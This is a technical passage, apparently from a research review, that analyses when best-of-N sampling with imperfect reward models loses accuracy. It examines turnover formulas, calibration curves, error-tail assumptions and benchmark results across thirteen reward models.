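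Yano and colleagues conclude that the families they tried describe real scores reasonably well. But for incorrect answers, no distribution in the table passed on more than 45% of problems. Passing is also weak evidence of a good fit, because the samples seem to have been small. The reported AIC values and average log-likelihoods imply only about 180 correct and 300 incorrect responses per problem, although 10,000 responses were available. The standard error of skewness is about 0.14 with 300 scores and 0.18 with 180, so moderate skew could go undetected. The smaller samples may also partly explain why correct answers passed more often.

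### The turnover formula

The means and variances give a rough forecast of when incorrect answers start to win. The highest of n Gaussian scores is about μ + σ√(2 log n). Yano and colleagues set this equal for correct answers (c) and incorrect answers (w):

μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n).

If correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger standard deviation, solving for n gives

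n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

At small n the means matter most, so the highest-scoring answer tends to be correct. As n increases, the square root grows slowly until the incorrect answers' larger standard deviation makes up for their lower mean. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. Small errors in this difference change the forecast greatly. Changing 0.3 to 0.25 raises n* to about 3,000, and changing it to 0.35 lowers n* to about 59.

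The formula gives correct and incorrect responses the same number of draws, so it leaves out the share of responses that are correct. Yano and colleagues tried a version that uses the actual shares and saw very little change in accuracy. The approximation √(2 log n) is also too high at practical sample sizes. For n = 260 it gives 3.3, while the highest of 260 standard Gaussian scores averages about 2.8.

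The paper notes that n* marks where the two maxima meet, not the exact optimal number of samples, but reports that n* agrees well with the optimum in simulations. This can't hold in general. Suppose half of the responses are correct, with scores that have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half are incorrect, with scores that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Numerical integration shows that best-of-N accuracy peaks at about 71% near N = 15, then falls to 64% at N = 260, the value of n*, and to 55% at N = 1,400.

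KL-regularized training has a similar turning point. Faria and Smith show that the ideal policy turns a mixture of two Gaussians into another one, with the same variances but different means and proportions. It follows that the odds of a correct answer change by a factor of

exp((μc − μw)/λ − (σw² − σc²)/(2λ²)).

In the same example, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to a maximum of 67% at λ = 0.69, then falls to 50% at λ = 0.345 and 2.6% at λ = 0.2.

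### Variance in the wrong tail

With the measured means and variances, the formula gives very different forecasts of n*. On GSM8K, n* is between about 18 and 280 for five of the reward models, but above 10¹⁶ for Skywork's Llama model. On the MATH responses from Llama-3-8B, it ranges from 4 for RAMO to over a million for Skywork's Llama model. On the MATH responses from Pythia-12B, it is about 40 for RAMO and above 10⁴⁰ for the other four models that give incorrect answers the larger variance. Incorrect answers therefore commonly have the larger variance, but the difference is often too small to matter.

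Even the low forecasts may be false alarms, because a large variance can come from either tail. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers are skewed to the left for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance probably comes from very low scores, and answers with those scores can't rank first.

For example, suppose 80% of incorrect answers have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 20% are gibberish, with Gaussian scores of mean −3 and the same standard deviation. The scores of all incorrect answers then have a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.56. If correct answers have Gaussian scores with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives an n* of about 5. But a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be correct here, so accuracy never falls as the developer draws more samples.

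The formula can also understate the risk. For Pythia-12B's MATH responses, four of the six reward models produce scores that are positively skewed for incorrect answers, and more so than for correct answers. The scores of incorrect answers may therefore have a longer upper tail than the nearly equal variances suggest.

The exception, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model on MATH, has the more favorable pattern. If both groups are Gaussian and correct answers have the larger variance, accuracy approaches 100% as n grows. Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate then falls only about as fast as a power of n, whereas with a perfect checker it would fall exponentially.

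### Predicting declines without labels

A developer who could label responses as correct would not need a reward model, so Yano and colleagues turned the formula into a rule that uses only scores. After each new response, the rule fits two Gaussians to the scores so far and treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers and the lower one as the scores of incorrect answers. Once there are at least 32 responses, sampling stops if the lower Gaussian is wider and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of responses already drawn.

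The researchers defend this reading of the two Gaussians by pointing out that correct answers usually have the higher mean, but this doesn't show that the fitted Gaussians correspond to correct and incorrect answers. Fitting two Gaussians to a single left-skewed hump tends to give a narrow one at higher scores and a wide one at lower scores, which meets the rule's condition even if every answer is correct.

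Small samples are another problem. If 32 scores are split evenly between two Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, the estimated difference between the standard deviations has a standard error of about 0.3, as large as the true difference. The rule also checks after every response, so a single bad fit can trigger a stop.

The researchers suggest requiring a mean gap of at least 1 before stopping. The share of cases where stopping could prevent a later recovery would then fall from 1.39% to 0.40%. They write that the rule could still stop 57.19% of possible cases of reward hacking, their term for a rise in accuracy followed by a fall. But that figure is a percentage of all cases, and it equals about 81% of the cases with the risky pattern.

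Yano and colleagues compare the rule's accuracy with that of ordinary best-of-N, on all problems and on those where reward hacking occurred. The table shows the results for a budget of 8,192 responses. They do not report how many declines the rule predicted correctly, how many it missed, or how many it predicted that did not occur.

| Reward model | Responses saved | All problems: best-of-N | All problems: with the rule | Reward hacking: best-of-32 | Reward hacking: best-of-8,192 | Reward hacking: with the rule |
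|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 1.7B | 27.6% | 37.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 4B | 21.0% | 37.5% | 37.6% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 27.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| AllenAI | 32.0% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

On the problems with reward hacking, the rule prevented between 29% and 44% of the drop in accuracy after 32 responses. This is only slightly better than chance. For Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, the rule prevented 34% of the drop, while stopping at 32 responses on a random 28% of problems would prevent about 28%.

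The results across all problems are more favorable to the rule. The same random stopping would lower that model's accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points, while the rule lowered it by less than 0.1. The rule therefore mostly avoids stopping where more samples would help. It may do this partly by stopping on problems where accuracy has already leveled off, which saves computation but doesn't require predicting a decline.

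Average accuracy was higher at 8,192 samples than at 32 for all four reward models in the table, even though the scores of incorrect answers had the larger variance on most problems. Gui and colleagues also found no statistically supported decline on two mathematics datasets with ordinary inputs and up to 256 samples. The failures they did find in public data were in code.

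## Correctness of the highest-scored responses across thirteen reward models

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues used labeled responses to count how many of the top scorers were correct for 13 reward models on five kinds of task. This count shows what best-of-N will select more directly than the means and variances of correct and incorrect answers' scores. Gui and colleagues also worked out how the number of correct top scorers depends on the distribution of the error.

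### From ranks to accuracy

The calibration curve Q(u), introduced earlier, gives the average gold reward at quantile u of a prompt's proxy scores. If the gold reward is correctness, Q(0.95) is the share of correct responses at the 95th percentile. The expected gold reward of best-of-N is a weighted average of this curve:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

The weight at quantile u is N·u^(N−1) because any of the N responses can score highest, and a response at quantile u ranks above the other N − 1 with probability u^(N−1).

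For example, suppose 60% of responses are correct up to the 90th percentile, 80% between the 90th and the 99th, and 30% above that. The integral becomes

V(N) = 0.6 × 0.9^N + 0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.9^N) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.99^N).

| N | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 61.5% |
| 16 | 15% | 69% |
| 46 | 37% | 61% |
| 256 | 92% | 34% |

Sampling helps at first and then does great harm. Yet a benchmark that averages over all responses would hardly show the defect, because the average would have risen only from 61.5% to 62% if 80% of the top 1% had been correct too.

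The same reasoning gives the value of one more response. After N responses, another one moves the top score past quantile u only if the best so far ranks below u and the new one ranks above it, which has probability u^N × (1 − u). In the example, the next response therefore adds 0.2 × 0.9^N × 0.1 to the accuracy through the rise at the 90th percentile and subtracts 0.5 × 0.99^N × 0.01 through the fall at the 99th. The gain exceeds the loss until N = 15, where accuracy peaks. In general, the effect of the next response depends mostly on the part of the curve near quantile N/(N + 1).

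### How often the accuracy can turn

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula before Gui and colleagues did. They stated a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, V(N) either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. V(N) could then only rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily, which would make overoptimization easy to manage.

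The theorem is too strong. Suppose 30% of responses are correct below the median, 70% from there to the 95th percentile, 30% up to the 99.9th, and 70% above. Accuracy then rises from 48% to 60% at N = 4, falls to 34% at N = 78, and climbs back towards 70%. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that requires a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with N.

Gui and colleagues proved a weaker version. V(N) can't have more turning points than the calibration curve, so if the curve has a single peak, V(N) does too. A developer can then safely stop at the first N where another response doesn't help. But averaging across prompts can produce several peaks even when each prompt's curve has only one, because easy prompts can peak early and hard ones late.

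This matters for HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues built on their theorem. It uses responses with both proxy and gold scores to find the N at which the slope of V(N) is zero. In the counterexample, the slope is zero near N = 4 and near N = 78, and the second is the worst possible choice.

Their experiments still show how quickly errors among the highest-scoring responses affect best-of-N. They drew 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the gold reward fall as the proxy score rose, but only at the top of the proxy's range. With the top 5% misjudged in this way, a softer selection rule with a tuned temperature beat best-of-N by 10% from about N = 50, where 92% of the best-of-N winners come from that 5%.

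### Independent error and bounded quality

Gui and colleagues then asked what kinds of error make the calibration curve fall. They assumed that the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, as Kwa and colleagues had in their first theorems on heavy tails, but they gave the gold reward a lower and an upper limit.

The mechanism is easiest to follow when quality is either 0 or 1. To reach a score s, a bad response needs an error of s, while a good one needs only s − 1. If p is the density of the error, then

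odds that the response is good = original odds × p(s − 1)/p(s).

The ratio measures how much rarer the larger error is. The table gives the chance that a response is good if half of all responses are good and the error has a scale of 1.

| Proxy score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 73% | 53% |

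Under Gaussian error, each further point of score is stronger evidence of quality than the last, so the quality of the highest-scored response approaches the best that exists. Under Laplace error, which has exponential tails, the evidence stops growing and accuracy levels off. Under heavy-tailed error, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the average quality of the highest-scored response returns to that of a random response, which Gui and colleagues call the prior mean.

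With Gaussian error and two quality levels, the failure rate falls more slowly than any power of N, the number of samples. With Student's t error, the remaining advantage over a random pick eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. At ν = 3, halving it takes eight times as many samples. Gui and colleagues also calculated the best N for two equally common quality levels. It was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and 22 to 24 for ν = 5, whether the error had a scale of 1 or 3.

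Even a rare heavy-tailed component eventually brings the curve back to the prior mean, but this can require a very large N. If one response in 100,000 gets an extreme score, accuracy at N = 100 changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Simulation results matched the theory. Quality was uniformly distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its correlation with the proxy ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. Gui and colleagues generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates in each setting. They counted a decline only if a 95% confidence interval for the drop from the peak to N = 512 excluded zero.

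- Gaussian error produced no decline at any of the six correlations, and neither did Laplace error.
- Student's t error with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at all six.
- With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theory says that it must eventually fall.

A better proxy delayed and reduced the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and cut the drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

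### Error that spreads most among bad responses

The weakest assumption here is that error is independent of quality. As explained earlier, if the error is Gaussian and its spread varies with quality, best-of-N converges on the quality level with the widest spread as N grows, and that level can be worse than a random pick. This holds whenever the spread is a continuous function of quality with a single maximum.

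Variation in the spread of errors isn't enough on its own to cause harm. Suppose the error is proportional to the magnitude of the gold reward, so that both very good and very bad responses have wide errors. If the worst response is further from zero than the best one, its error is wider and best-of-N ends up with the worst quality. If they are equally far from zero, their errors are equally wide, and best-of-N favors the good responses because their quality is higher.

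Gui and colleagues simulated 12 cases in which the spread of the errors rose or fell exponentially with quality. When the best responses had the widest errors, the quality of the highest-scored response was greatest at N = 512 in all six cases. When the worst responses had the widest errors, quality declined in four of six cases. At a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 1.94. Since the best possible quality was 1.73 and a random response averages 0, the highest-scored response at N = 512 was worse than the average random response.

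At a correlation of 0.8, the proxy ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but quality peaked at N = 32 and then fell by 0.60. A reward model can therefore do well on a benchmark of pairs and still be badly wrong about the responses it scores highest.

These cases are extreme, however. The error's standard deviation was 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. In the mathematics data from *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, the corresponding ratio for incorrect to correct answers never exceeded 1.9. Even the simulations showed no decline by N = 512 when the correlation was 0.9 or 0.95.

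### Five tasks, 65 combinations

The real data come from a public benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark is meant to predict how well a reward model would work in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) without running the training. It contains 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The prompts, about 512 per task, cover competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP-Plus) and instructions that a program can check (IFEval).

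Gui and colleagues used scores from 13 reward models on these responses, which gives 65 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they calculated the tail excess, which is the accuracy of the four highest-scored responses out of 32 minus the average accuracy of all 32. A negative value means that the four highest-scored responses include fewer correct ones than four random responses would on average.

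Six of the 13 reward models had a negative tail excess on MBPP-Plus, the coding task. No other combinations did, so these six make up 9% of the total. The table shows the accuracy lost between the best N and N = 32, in percentage points.

| Reward model on MBPP-Plus | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 53.7% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
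| Skywork Llama 8B | 51.4% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46.4% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron 340B | 47.7% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45.2% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling 7B | 38.7% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus shows a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. For the last four models in the table, a single random response was better than the highest-scored response from any larger sample. These models also ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so they were bad at judging these programs in general, not only the highest-scored ones. None of the six resembles the simulated case, in which a proxy that ranked most pairs correctly failed at high scores.

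Nemotron failed despite having 340 billion parameters. Skill on other tasks didn't prevent failure either. In a separate test by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2 7B picked the correct response from 73% of mathematics pairs but only 44% of coding pairs. Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and had people vote on the results. The version trained with InternLM2 7B came third of the nine and beat the original model, so this reward model still had some use for general training despite failing on one coding task.

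Starling 7B-alpha's scores for generated text looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, but selecting programs by the model's scores lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.

### Polished programs that fail their tests

The incorrect programs that these six reward models ranked highest tended to look better than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and had three more lines. They were slightly more likely to parse, define the requested function and include a description of it, and they more often came with an explanation outside the code. But they were 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or test assertions.

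Length may be part of the problem. A naive baseline in the benchmark that favors verbose responses had a negative tail excess on all five tasks. When Frick and colleagues gave it one correct and one incorrect program, it chose the correct one only 31% of the time. The longer program was therefore usually the wrong one in this set, so even a mild preference for length hurts accuracy. The prompts may have contributed. Some language models had been giving almost identical programs, so Frick and colleagues told them to write comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied.

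The failures also depend on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on Llama 3's programs and lost 1.1 points of accuracy between the peak and N = 32, while on Claude 3 Haiku's programs its tail excess was −12.7 points and it lost 17.8 points of accuracy. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between language models. An N that is safe for one language model may therefore not be safe for another.

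Frick and colleagues had already noticed in 2024 that many reward models overoptimize on MBPP-Plus.

### Mathematics with the question removed

For a deeper sample, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. They scored the answers with four reward models, three from Skywork's V2 series and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, the data did not support a decline in any of the eight curves, one for each reward model on each dataset.

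With the question removed, the accuracy of best-of-N with the Tülu model on MATH now peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 percentage points by N = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). The other seven curves still showed no statistically supported decline.

Removing the question also changed the format, because the answer then appeared as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. The Tülu model's failure may therefore not have been caused by the missing question. Two further tests kept the usual format, one with a placeholder for the question and one with the question from a different problem.

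| Input to the Tülu model | Pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess in the top 1% | Peak N | Drop by N = 256 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Placeholder and answer | 69.8% | +5.0 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

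The decline disappeared with the placeholder, so the missing question alone can't explain it. The change of role is the more likely cause. The reward model also ranked pairs almost as well with the placeholder as with the real question, so its scores for mathematics seem to depend mostly on the answer itself.

The answer-only case is the clearest example in these data of a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly but fails on the responses it scores highest. The top-scored answers were slightly shorter than the rest, so excess length wasn't the cause. They also contained fewer equations and less often put the final answer in the required box.

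Accuracy on mathematics can decline with ordinary inputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more cautious version of best-of-N, reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as N grew under standard best-of-N. The concentration of failures in code is therefore specific to these reward models and responses.

### Predicting when to draw fewer samples

Gui and colleagues also tested whether the calibration curve could help a developer choose N. They split the prompts for each combination into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the N up to 32 that worked best there and checked it on the other half. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. In nine of them, eight on MBPP-Plus and one on GPQA, a lower N improved accuracy by a statistically supported amount.

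They then compared three ways of predicting these nine cases. The AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk to a random case where a lower N helped than to a random one where it didn't. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Low share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
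| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

Tail excess and pair accuracy are both excellent predictors, and with only nine cases from a handful of reward models, the difference between them is well within the margin of error. For these data, a developer who already knows the pair accuracy on the relevant task gains little from also measuring tail excess. Tail excess would be more useful for a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly but gives its highest scores to incorrect responses, as in the simulations.

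The spread of the scores did no better than chance because a histogram of scores mixes correct and incorrect responses without showing which is which. Suppose half of the responses have Gaussian scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Of the responses that score above 4, 94% come from the wider group. As N grows, best-of-N selects from the wider group almost every time, so whether it succeeds depends on whether that group is correct, and the histogram is the same either way.

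The ratio between the densities of correct and incorrect responses at the top of the score range determines how often the highest-scored responses are correct, and estimating it requires labels. Any method that sets N or a selection rule from the scores alone, including Best-of-Tails, can estimate how much the proxy score will rise but needs an additional assumption to tell whether correctness will rise too.

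Lowering N where the tail excess was negative improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A selection rule that used all 32 responses but favored the top ranks less strongly improved accuracy by 9.2 points on the six and by 0.7 points on average over all 65.

### The region that 32 responses can't resolve

The highest-scored of 32 responses is in the top 1% of scores about 27% of the time, so its accuracy is an average over responses above and below the 99th percentile. If 66% of these highest-scored responses are correct, the calibration curve may be flat at 66%, or it may be at 80% up to the 99th percentile and 30% above it. At N = 256, the expected accuracy would be 66% with the flat curve and 34% with the other.

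A defect at higher scores is even harder to detect. If 80% of responses were correct at every rank except the top 0.1%, where none were, accuracy at N = 32 would fall by 2.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 512 prompts. At N = 1,000, accuracy would be 29%. Gui and colleagues proved that, in general, no sample of responses, however large, can rule out a decline at an N beyond its own size. The positive tail excess in 59 combinations is therefore evidence of safety only up to N = 32.

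The benchmark also provides little evidence about the hardest prompts because it contains few of them. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that a language model always or never answered correctly, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses. Developers have the most reason to draw many samples on the hardest prompts, and a few overrated responses can most easily outrank the rare correct ones there. The results are also averages over prompts, so gains on some can hide declines on others.

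Larger collections could fill part of this gap. With 256 answers per problem, the mathematics experiment had between two and three responses in the top 1%. The collection used in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* has 10,000 responses per problem, or 100 in the top 1%. That would also be enough to plot how quickly incorrect responses become rarer as the score rises. Gui and colleagues recommend this test for distinguishing Gaussian, exponential and heavy-tailed errors, but they didn't attempt it on the public data because 32 responses per prompt are too few.
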